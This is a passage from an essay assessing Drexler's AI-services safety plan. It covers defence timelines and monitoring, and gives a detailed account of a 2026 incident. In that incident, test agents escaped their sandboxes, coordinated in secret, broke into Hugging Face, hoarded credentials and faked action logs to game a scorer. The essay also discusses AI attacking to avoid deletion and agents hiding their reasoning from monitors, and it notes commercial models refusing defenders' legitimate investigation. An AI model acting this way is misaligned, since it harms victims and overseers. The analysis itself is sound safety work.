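| Design contests | 4 | 1 |
| Political decisions and funding | 6 | 6 |
| Building and installation | 14 | 10 |
| Total needed for defence (*D*) | 24 | 17 |
| Preparation period (*P*) | 36 | 9 |
| Result | Ready 12 months early | Ready 8 months late |

In the first case, services are very good at bounded tasks, but a builder needs three years of research to make a system that plans well over long periods. In the second case, the services are better. They finish the contests in a month and speed up factories, so the defenders need seven months less than before. But a builder can also use them to assemble a general agent in nine months, before the defenders are ready.

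As the second case illustrates, stronger services may shorten *P* more than *D*. Building an agent is mostly software work, which strong services can speed up a great deal. Defence also involves manufacturing, construction and legislation, which are harder to speed up. Drexler expects a threatened civilisation to mobilise enormous resources, but extra money does more to enlarge a defence than to speed it up.

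Drexler's own estimates make it doubtful that a shortage of computing power would hold the builder back. He compares the resources that machines and brains use for similar tasks, and concludes that a computer performing 10^15 operations a second may have about ten times the brain's basic capacity, or more. The reviewer who proposed watching for broad goals as a fire alarm found this worrying, because it meant that existing supercomputers were powerful enough and many organisations might be able to build strong AI. He thought one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis was its dependence on responsible organisations being well ahead of everyone else.

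Defenders can improve their chances by starting early. In the second case, eight months of work before the strong services arrived would have made the defences ready just as the agent appeared. Some of that work is worth doing anyway, since spare electrical equipment helps after a storm and secure software stops ordinary thieves. Defences can also arrive in stages, as a country might repair its software within weeks but need years to protect its power stations.

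General agents might also attack before they are strong. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests several reasons. An AI that expects its makers to delete it might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. Others might be overconfident, or want something much less ambitious than control of the world. The paper also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. Weak early attacks would be easier to defeat and would warn people to prepare, but they could do a lot of damage if they came before even the simplest defences were ready.

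### Would the side with more resources win?

Drexler writes that security systems could have "arbitrarily large advantages in resources" for planning, gathering intelligence and taking action. If so, defenders might win even without much preparation.

The best-known argument for this comes from Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources, and AI systems with goals that people don't share control the other 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If each group copied the AI systems' strategy equally well, each of the 100 players could expect to end up with 1% of the influence over the long-run future, so people could expect to keep 99%.

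The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof that the second player in certain board games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could steal it. Christiano adapts the idea to people who don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips can pursue them directly, but people would have to copy its methods to gain flexible influence, then decide later how to use that influence.

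Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might be unable to build smart AI systems that do what they want, and so couldn't copy a strategy that depended on having them. Drexler's services are meant to solve this problem, so his defence works only if the services are reliable.

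Several of the other failures would help an agent even if people's own AI systems worked perfectly.

| Weakness | What an agent could do | Why people couldn't simply copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | Threaten to spread disease or ruin ecosystems | The agent may not need food or clean air |
| Human minds | Change what people want, so that their AI systems follow new instructions | People want to keep talking to one another |
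| Something to lose | Threaten to destroy the world unless it gets a large share | People would not want to carry out the threat |
| Disagreement | Cooperate closely with AI systems whose goals are easy to state and combine | People have many goals that are hard to combine |
| Other priorities | Spend everything on gaining influence | People also spend resources on living well |

The last row can make a large difference. If people spend only a tenth of their 99% on influencing the future, they spend 9.9 units against the AI's one, so the AI's share of the effort is about 9% instead of 1%. Christiano thought this problem would probably be manageable, because people could tax those who saved for influence, and most of what people want is compatible with defending themselves. He also observed that a majority can often stop a hostile minority instead of copying it.

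Another problem with using the assumption to argue for safety is that an expected share of 99% could mean either that people are certain to keep nearly everything or that they have a 1% chance of losing everything. If each hostile agent independently had a 1% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeded would pass 50% after 69 agents. Defenders would need to reduce the risk from each agent to almost nothing, or limit how many agents people built.

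In a 2022 essay on defending the world against out-of-control AGIs, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that it would be enough for careful developers to build powerful AI first. Destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and careful developers are constrained by laws, borders and their own uncertainty about whether their AI is trustworthy. An out-of-control agent has none of these constraints. If the best defence against a spreading computer infection were to enter millions of privately owned computers without permission and repair them, a runaway agent could break into those computers at once, while the defenders would still be checking whether they were legally allowed to.

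Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence or on superpowers like those Bostrom described. AI systems with roughly human abilities could still win if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and worked together. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the world is safe as long as no AI has superpowers. In a services world, though, most AI systems would be working for people, so the argument also requires many of them to turn against people. Drexler relies on varied systems checking one another to prevent this, but that is harder when most of them are adapted from the same few models.

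Dai found a deeper problem with Christiano's assumption. Because people make mistakes and don't understand very subtle strategies, an AI that defers to its user's judgement will do worse than an agent that pursues its own goal. Christiano answered that the user could give a broad instruction, such as to gain flexible influence and keep it under the user's control. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow instructions to argue that an AI was safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano replied that he meant what people would want after reflection, and that the narrow methods were only steps in training the final system.

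Drexler's defenders face much the same difficulty. A service that does only what a person has understood and approved is easier to trust, but it may lose to an agent whose strategy nobody has understood.

### Secret advantages and first moves

So far the defenders have had more resources than any single agent. This might not last if one country gained a large technical lead. A commenter on the early review compared Drexler's world to water heated past its boiling point without bubbles forming. In that world, everyone has the means to seize power, but nobody tries because others would stop them. The commenter recalled Drexler saying that taking over the world would involve overthrowing the Chinese government, which would go after anyone who made a credible attempt.

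The commenter then imagined that the United States invented much better hardware for running AI and kept it secret. Even if the best software leaked abroad, only the United States would have the machines to run it, so other countries might be unable to deter American action. Drexler recognises that fast progress with privately owned tools could open wide gaps between competitors, but his framework offers no way to prevent this.

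Even if countries had equal abilities, the situation might not be stable. The commenter asked what would happen if everyone's services reported that whoever attacked first was certain to win. Each country would then have a reason to attack before the others did. Or perhaps a country could defeat the first attacker only by taking control of the world for a while itself, which would still leave people under a single ruler.

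These objections don't show that the first attacker would have the advantage, because that depends on technologies that don't exist yet. That is why Drexler wants to run design contests before anyone has to rely on the results. But the contests would also teach the participants how to attack. If the results showed that attackers usually win, somebody would have to keep that secret while others looked for a solution.

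In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a 2025 essay in *AI Prospects*, Drexler says that radical uncertainty about AI and its military uses favours security through cooperation between rival states. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he adds that working defences and ways to verify them would give governments something concrete to discuss, especially if advanced AI helped to produce detailed analyses that anyone could examine. This would remove some reasons to strike first, but the governments would still have to agree.

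### A guard with no goals of its own

A defence run by superintelligent AI could itself become the threat it is supposed to guard against. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding this with a "Scientist AI". It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It would not pursue goals in the world.

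Yoshua Bengio and colleagues expect that society may deploy powerful general agents whether or not this is wise, so they suggest using a Scientist AI to supervise them. During an agent's training, the Scientist AI would look for dangerous behaviour, devise difficult tests and suggest safer versions of the agent. After release, it would estimate the chance of harm from each action the agent proposed. If the estimate was above a set limit, the system would block the action or replace it with another.

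The limit would have to cover the combined risk of many actions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the system blocks any action with more than a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that took 100,000 actions, each just below the limit and each an independent risk, would have about a 63% chance of causing one. A long plan could also be dangerous even if each step looked harmless, so the supervisor would need to judge the whole plan, which is harder if the agent hides its goals. Bengio and colleagues say they don't yet know whether their guardrail would guarantee absolute safety, particularly against such an agent.

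The guardrail also works only if the agent's builder connects it, and the builders in this objection, who ignore other people's caution, could leave it out. A Scientist AI could still help to defend against their agents by predicting attacks or evaluating defences, but somebody or something else would have to act on its output. For stronger guarantees, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests limiting how developers design the agent itself, and proposes that they start by turning a Scientist AI into an agent. This might make the agent safer, but it would not stop builders who ignore the proposal.

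Drexler also considers how developers could get trustworthy systems from AI they don't trust. They could return to an earlier version that was still safe, repeat its development under different conditions, and make several systems compete to produce the smallest possible program that can learn many kinds of task. Making the program this small would remove all unnecessary knowledge. A program that can learn to play Go doesn't need to know that Go is a game, and a program that knows nothing about people or geography can't plan to take over the world. Developers could then train this program to provide services. This is an ingenious way to get a safe learner, but a useful guard would have to know a great deal. A security service that has never learned any chemistry can't recognise a bomb, so developers would have to put back much of the knowledge they had removed.

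### Would the guard have to be an agent?

One reader of Drexler's report thought that an "AI police" service might be less effective than police who were agents themselves. A worldwide guard does seem to need four of the five features of a general agent. It needs broad abilities to recognise many kinds of attack, it has to run for as long as the danger lasts, it must often act without being asked, and its goal, "keep the world safe", is open-ended. The fifth feature, self-modification, seems unnecessary.

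Drexler argues that AI can help people design and carry out security policies without becoming a single agent pursuing one goal. People would keep control of strategy and leave fast tactics to services. One service might inspect shipments of dangerous materials, while another might use a fixed set of equipment to protect a particular group of power stations until the end of the year. The second service would be an agent by Drexler's working test, but its goal would expire at the end of the year. The people in charge would have to renew the job, which would give them a regular opportunity to change or cancel it.

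This arrangement works best against attacks that the designers have foreseen. If an unfamiliar attack develops over weeks, people can ask their advisory services for new options and choose one. If the attack succeeds within minutes, the guard either invents its own response or fails. Defenders might then give the guard wide freedom in emergencies, when mistakes would be most dangerous. They could reduce the need for this with defences that require no clever decisions, such as spare equipment, stronger walls and systems disconnected from the internet.

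Dai raised a related doubt when he and Shah discussed whether services could also protect people from their own mistakes. Shah suggested a service that would predict how disruptive a new technology might be. Dai replied that there would be little historical data to train it on, and that a narrow system could easily miss something new. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have created many of the dangerous technologies, and the reasoner could replace many of the separate services. A system that has to recognise new kinds of attack seems to face the same problem. People probably couldn't build such a system entirely from narrow parts, though I don't think this means it must have open-ended goals.

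### What the surveillance would cost

Drexler's third step requires someone to watch anybody who might be dangerous. How many people that includes depends on how much computing power it takes to build a general agent. Inspectors might watch a thousand buildings if it takes a huge data centre, but they might have to watch millions of homes if a few ordinary computers are enough.

Even an accurate monitoring system would then flag many innocent people. Suppose ten million people own enough computing power to build a dangerous agent, and ten of them are doing so. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If defenders had to monitor only a thousand data centres, the same error rate would produce about one false alarm. These numbers are invented, but they show why defenders have a strong reason to act while general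 agents are still expensive to build.

Drexler acknowledges that crude security might require strong interventions or strict limits on what people could own, but expects better designs to allow milder measures. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) develops this into what Drexler calls structured transparency, which means controlling exactly what information a monitoring system reveals, to whom and for what purpose. For instance, a sealed device in a data centre might report whether anyone had trained a model above an agreed size without revealing anything else about the model or its owner's business. The people being monitored could withdraw permissions under agreed rules, and governments could prove they were keeping a military agreement without exposing all their secrets.

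This could make surveillance much less intrusive, but the system would have to be reliable, and people would have to trust that it collected nothing else. It also works best when the defenders know which question to ask. Whether anyone trained a model above a certain size is a question with a clear answer, but finding out whether anyone is preparing an attack of a kind we haven't thought of may require access to almost everything.

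Drexler argues that strong security could also protect freedom. Some AI systems may be persons, and writers worried about safety have sometimes suggested that people would have to stunt them, enslave them or prevent them from existing. If reliable security services could enforce a small set of laws, human and artificial persons might live together without such measures. Human builders could also be freer, because a society that can contain a dangerous agent has less need to forbid research that might lead to one.

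Much depends on who controls the security services. The commenter who worried about secret advantages also feared that a few people with full access to AI services would become rulers whom nobody could remove. Drexler wants the services to be impartial but leaves open which laws and constitutions could keep them so. He also rejects making one well-intentioned general agent the ruler of the world, partly because powerful countries would probably attack anyone who tried. A worldwide guard with overwhelming resources could provoke the same reaction, because a government that saw a rival installing one could not easily tell whether it would be used only against general agents.

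## What AI-run attacks and AI-aided defence have shown so far

Computer security is the only field where events have begun to test the claim that well-equipped defenders could contain a dangerous agent. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was running the agents in a security test and didn't know they were doing this.

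### An attack that began as a test

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its newest models could break into software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent attacks a program and brings back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents. OpenAI had turned off its product safeguards to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

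The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. One agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes for the others in the internal store that supplied software to the sandboxes. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

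Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI now sells.

As with many builders, something that any one agent is unlikely to do can become likely when there are many agents. To use invented figures, if OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and each independently had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one would do so was about 86%. METR found that at least two agents had the idea, since another agent had set up a different, less popular board about five hours earlier. After that, the agents' choices were far from independent, because each newcomer found a group already at work.

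*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's initial conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR found instead that most of the agents that joined the attack did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked and then fool it. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

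Each agent had a bounded task, but the group did not behave like a set of bounded services. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for what they called the "swarm". Drexler had warned about this kind of unplanned agent-like behaviour. The translator in his example gains nothing by gathering resources, but an agent with an impossible task and a huge budget never reaches a point where it can stop.

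OpenAI also found that agents using exceptional amounts of computation to reason did most of the damage. Tighter computation budgets would probably have prevented much of it, which supports Drexler's insistence on bounded resources. However, the agents partly got around their budgets by pooling work across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

ExploitGym resembles the design contests in Drexler's plan, because OpenAI used it to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Anyone who follows the plan will therefore have to contain the contests before seeing any results.

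### How long people took to notice

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists several occasions when staff could have stopped the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing both |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
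| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | OpenAI took the store offline, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and then to link its agents to Hugging Face |

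OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the message board was.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its data was safe. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its own role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

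The agents moved much faster than either company. Over a weekend, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control of several clusters in under 13 hours. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alarms, but nobody connected them or treated them as urgent while the attack was under way. The agents' last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

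Hugging Face's defenders deserve only part of the credit for ending the attack. METR found that a large fraction of the agents stopped early on 12 July because their runs ended, for reasons it could not establish. Others kept attacking OpenAI's own systems for another week. On 19 July an agent from a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage before their runs ended, and used them to regain administrator access.

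OpenAI then needed several days to shut everything down, although it owned the models and knew where they ran. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. The company halted work with the main model on 25 July and found one more version from the same family running on 29 July. Outsiders would have a much harder job shutting down agents whose builder refused to cooperate.

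The damage was modest for an intrusion this deep. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had reached five datasets containing test solutions, and it found no changes to its public models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This helps explain why the damage was modest, so we can't credit the defences alone.

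### What AI did for the defenders

Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that language models sorting through its security data first revealed the attack. The company then had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, work out the order of the attack and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of the days people would usually have needed. The attacking agents had disguised the secrets they stole, and according to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of what a search that undid the disguise recovered.

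Hugging Face's defenders first tried commercial AI models, which refused to help. Investigating an attack means submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which is published so that anyone can run it. Running it on the company's own machines also meant that the stolen credentials were not sent to an outside provider.

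Byrnes had predicted that rules would slow careful people while leaving a runaway agent free, and the refusals are a small, real example. OpenAI had removed its agents' safeguards for the test, while the safeguards on the victim's own tools hindered the victim. Hugging Face does not blame safety measures in general, and advises companies to have their own model tested and ready before an attack. The episode also complicates any plan to protect the world by keeping strong models in few hands, since the defenders relied on a model that attackers could also download.

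According to a summary from SANS, a security training organisation, the agents also left behind so much confusing material, including test code that looked like real malware, that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies rather than work out which parts were safe. The summary, whose author helped write a longer post-mortem, also recommends planting fake passwords and fake systems, because an AI agent can't easily tell them from real ones and any attempt to use one reveals the intruder.

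Hugging Face lacked the advantage in resources that Drexler expects defenders to have. OpenAI gave some of these agents much more computation than its customers can buy, and Hugging Face is a far smaller company than OpenAI. Society as a whole had more resources than the agents, but for most of those two days only one firm was using its resources against them. An advantage in total resources protects people only if help arrives before the attack ends or the defences are already in place.

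Some of those defences would have been easy to put in place. In noze's reading, the worst moments came from ordinary mistakes, such as giving an account far more access than it needed. Hugging Face could have corrected them years earlier without any AI. Such work would count towards the preparation Drexler wants even if no general agent ever appeared.

### A careful builder's accident

The objection tends to divide builders into a careful majority and a reckless exception, as does Drexler's category of bad-actor risk. The July attack fits neither group, because it happened while OpenAI was running a test meant to make its models safer, on a model it did not plan to sell.

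One answer is that OpenAI was not careful enough. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring was inadequate. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* quotes his claim that it "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight". OpenAI accepts that earlier signals could have led it to act sooner, but says the guardrails in its public products would have caught the behaviour. That is reassuring about the products but less so about testing, because developers will keep removing guardrails to find out what a new model can do.

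Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents in their own tests during 2026. Calling all four companies reckless would preserve the distinction between careful and reckless builders, but hardly any leading developers would then count as careful.

The earlier calculation therefore has to include accidents. Suppose only three companies can train the strongest models, none of them wants a general agent, and each has a 10% chance per year of a serious accident in testing. The chance of at least one accident is 27% in one year and 79% over five. The 10% rate is made up, and companies can learn from one another's accidents, which should lower it. An agreement among the three not to build general agents would not remove this risk unless it also covered how they test.

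Unlike a deliberate attacker, a builder whose AI attacks by accident wants to help. OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face, warned the maker of the faulty software store and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. But the outside inquiry was limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the quality of its safeguards was out of scope. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of how well it responded.

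### Attackers who meant it

Malicious use has moved in the same direction. In May 2026 Google announced that it had caught criminals with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google believed that AI had helped to develop it. The criminals had planned to use it widely, and Google said that finding it first may have prevented this. If so, it is a success for defence of the kind Drexler hopes for.

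By November Google's analysts had found a more independent system, which Otto (2026) describes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. It watches for security updates to popular software, compares the old and new versions to infer what was wrong, and attacks sites that have not yet updated. According to Google, no person takes part at any stage. The victims included French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name the group, but based on comments in their code, it believes the operators speak Russian.

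This system is not a general agent, because it does one kind of work and shows no sign of changing itself. But its job has no natural end, and it picks its next target without being asked. Companies have shown little interest in buying systems with open-ended goals. Criminals may be different, since a thief who leaves a program running suffers little of the harm when it goes too far.

Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and Google may also have become better at finding them. Google says the new tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. When the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, but defenders still had to take the time to check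 them.

According to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google thinks people working at human speed can't feasibly defend against machine-speed attacks, and it offers a service that uses AI to find and repair flaws. Google has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face weekend also supports it. The need for speed also means that defenders will be under pressure to drop human approval from their own systems, as drug companies and trading firms might.

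### Giving defenders a head start

AI developers have begun to restrict access to some new models so that trusted organisations can repair their software before equally strong models reach everyone else. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, a limited release in April 2026. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, the aim was to let people fix flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way.

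The gap between the best closed models and open ones gives a rough measure of how long the head start lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

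Four months is a short time to prepare, and it is only the delay before other people get a similar model. That delay does not protect anyone from the developer's own accidents. Hugging Face had no head start over a model that existed only inside OpenAI, and it was not among those with special access to a stronger one.

To protect software from a flaw, its maker has to find the flaw and write a fix, and then every user has to install it. AI can greatly speed up finding flaws and writing fixes, but installation depends on thousands of organisations, many of which delay updates because an update can break something else.

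Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from the published fix. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes an August 2026 campaign in which an attacker, who had probably used AI to build and test the attack, hit hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in printer-management software were disclosed. Finding an unknown flaw may require one of the strongest models, but working it out from a published fix requires a much less capable one. The months-long head start therefore ends when a fix comes out, and users then have a few days to install it.

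The table shows the share of users still exposed after a fix appears if half of those remaining install it in each period. The periods are only examples.

| Half of the remaining users update every | Still exposed after 4 days | After 60 days | After 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 67% | 0.3% | Almost none |
| 30 days | 91% | 25% | 6% |
| 90 days | 97% | 63% | 40% |

If half of the remaining unprotected users install a fix every 30 days, a fix released at the start of a four-month head start would protect 94% of users by the end. But an attacker who needed only four days would still find nine in ten users exposed. Early access to strong models helps most when users install fixes almost at once, which usually means letting software update itself.

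OpenAI's experience suggests that repairing flaws one at a time may not be enough. It fixed one flaw in its software store on 5 and 6 July, but the agents were using another by 8 July. They exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the store between 26 June and 13 July. On 19 July they also used a published flaw in an operating system that OpenAI had not yet updated. OpenAI finally stopped them by removing the store from the research environment and denying the sandboxes outside access. The drawback is that OpenAI had installed the store because its researchers needed it.

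### Physical attacks and stronger agents

Software is unusually easy to defend in some respects. A company can copy a fix to every machine at almost no cost, cut a network connection in a moment and replace damaged systems with clean copies. None of these measures would work against a new disease or repair a wrecked power station. With a four-month head start, defenders could finish little of the building work that Drexler's physical defences require.

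Physical attackers need materials, equipment and people to move them, and inspectors can look for all of these. An agent that breaks into a computer needs only a connection. The speed of the July attack therefore doesn't show whether attacks involving biology or power grids would be fast or slow.

The July agents were also poor at hiding. They celebrated their discoveries on a board that investigators could later read in full, got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some learned to fake entries in the records of their own actions, but Greenblatt describes the fakes investigators saw as tests that were easy to notice. He found that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. An agent that meant to stay hidden would have left defenders much less evidence.

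OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that it might be the last one people get. Early, clumsy attacks help defenders by showing what to repair while the damage is still small. This one led OpenAI to isolate its tests more strictly and to spend much more on monitoring what its models write as they reason. That monitoring works only if models keep writing down what they are doing, and a stronger agent that understood this would have a reason to stop writing it down.

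## Does the services plan assume that everyone holds back?

Some people who defend Drexler's plan answer the objection by saying that the plan already assumes people will do their advanced work with services and leave general agents alone. On this view, if someone builds an agent anyway, that is a failure to carry out the plan, not a fault in it. But if people can't keep to the plan, it is a poor one, just as a treatment is poor if most patients can't keep taking the pills.

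Defenders of the services plan can mean three things when they reply that everyone holds back. They may be assuming restraint to see whether a services world would be worth having. They may be predicting restraint because they think general agents would add too little to be worth building. Or they may expect services to bring it about by making it easier to reach agreements and catch anyone who breaks them.

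### Stipulated, predicted or produced

Drexler says in his report that his model both describes how AI will develop and prescribes how it should. He argues that developers already build AI as services, that they can extend this approach to superintelligent-level systems, and that it suits safety, so he recommends that they keep to it deliberately. He considers it fortunate that his forecast and advice match, because developers will adopt safety measures more readily if these don't slow their work.

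The forecast and the advice are sometimes hard to tell apart. Drexler writes more than once that strong services "will (or readily could)" come before general agents. "Will" is a forecast, but "readily could" means only that people have the option, and a reader can accept that and still doubt that people will take it.

When he introduces his four defensive steps, he clearly stipulates that the defences already exist, and sets aside the "thorny, path-dependent questions" of what people will perceive, want and do. This is a reasonable way to judge a goal, just as an engineer can work out whether a finished bridge would carry trains without knowing whether the city will pay for it.

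However, Drexler does not assume that nobody ever builds a general agent. The finished defences are supposed to work whatever a hostile agent wants, and he writes of people coexisting with agents that don't share their values. He does assume that enough powerful people cooperate to build the defences and that nobody interrupts them. This is a large assumption, though smaller than assuming that everyone holds back forever.

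Defenders who predict that people will hold back rely on Drexler's argument that a general agent would bring no practical advantage. But Drexler thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it, so the prediction can't apply to everyone. Even if services are just as good, Ngo expects researchers to be biased towards building a single agent with goals, because people think in terms of individuals with goals.

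Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* summarizes the model as claiming that services would make it much easier to prevent people from building general agents with unbounded goals, by improving coordination and enabling surveillance, "if the political will can be mustered". *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists two related themes in Drexler's work: commitments that others can verify could calm a race, and very large shared gains would make cooperation more attractive.

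In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argues that fighting over them would start to look silly, because cooperating would be a safer way to gain. Suppose two countries each control half the world's resources, and AI multiplies the total by a thousand. If they share the gain equally, each has a thousand times what it has now, or about ten doublings. Seizing the other half would add one more doubling. If a government values each doubling equally, and a failed attempt would leave it with what it has today, it should try only if it is more than about 91% sure of winning.

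This is a good argument for caution by governments that would be content with a large share. But a ruler who values the second half of the world as much as the first would attack at any chance of winning above 50%. The argument also doesn't affect a curious builder, who isn't trying to win resources from anyone.

Verification could also reduce the fear that drives arms races. Countries usually can't tell whether a rival is arming to defend itself or to attack, so each responds to the other's weapons with more of its own. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* points out that this could change if a country could prove that what it was building was only for defence. If it took three dollars of defence to neutralise one dollar of attack, a country facing $10 billion of attacking weapons could then spend $30 billion on defences without alarming its neighbours. The approach fails in any field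 where attack is so cheap that no affordable defence would be enough.

### Is the reply circular?

If a defender answers the objection by saying that the plan assumes nobody will build a general agent, critics can say that the defender has denied the objection without giving a reason.

Ngo expects that people will eventually be able to build unified agents that pursue their goals without limit. He thinks these agents will overtake superintelligent services because the agents will have a more efficient internal structure and will try harder to improve themselves. He says we shouldn't rely on global coordination to prevent this, "because it's hard and humans are generally bad at it".

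Stipulating that everyone holds back is not circular, because it isn't a prediction about what people will do, but it doesn't answer the objection either. Someone who stipulates restraint can conclude that a services world would be safer than a world of general agents, but not that trying to create a services world would keep people safe. A world that one builder of a general agent can wreck is also a worse goal than a world that can survive several, so anyone recommending a services world still has to show that its defences would work.

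Predicting restraint isn't circular either, as long as there is independent evidence that general agents add little. Ngo's remark about coordination doesn't apply to this version. Modern navies, for example, have no treaty against going back to sailing ships and don't need one, because none of them wants to. Ngo's arguments about integrated systems and human approval do apply.

The charge of circularity is most serious against the claim that services will produce restraint. Services could draft a treaty, predict its effects and inspect data centres, but governments would first have to agree to the inspections. People would therefore need some coordination before they could build the tools that are supposed to make coordination easy. Ngo's summary includes a condition about political will, which is what the objection questions.

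Earlier agreements suggest that people are more likely to hold back when they have substitutes and others can detect violations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a large secret weapons programme. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did much better. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and scientists could measure the banned gases in the air. In 2018 such measurements showed that someone was producing one of these gases again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

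People seem to coordinate better when they have a good substitute for what they are giving up and can see who is cheating. AI services could help with both, by being the substitute and doing some of the inspecting. This is a reason to be less pessimistic than Ngo, but only if services can replace most of what a general agent would offer. The software that turns a model into an agent is also much harder to detect than a gas.

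In the discussion of Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai worried that the services most important for safety might appear late, because they depend on many simpler ones, or might not be part of the system of services. He also thought it would be hard to limit access to the simpler services. Shah agreed. An inspector that two hostile governments both trust will probably arrive late, but services that write software, which someone building a general agent needs most, are already on sale.

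Drexler suggests starting cooperation with interim guidelines that record what good developers already do, such as testing systems on bounded tasks and building them from separate parts. The guidelines would add almost no burden, and drawing them up would get developers and safety researchers used to working together, so that they could extend the rules as AI became more powerful. This avoids the circle, because nobody has to give anything up at the start. But it doesn't show that developers would keep cooperating once the rules became burdensome.

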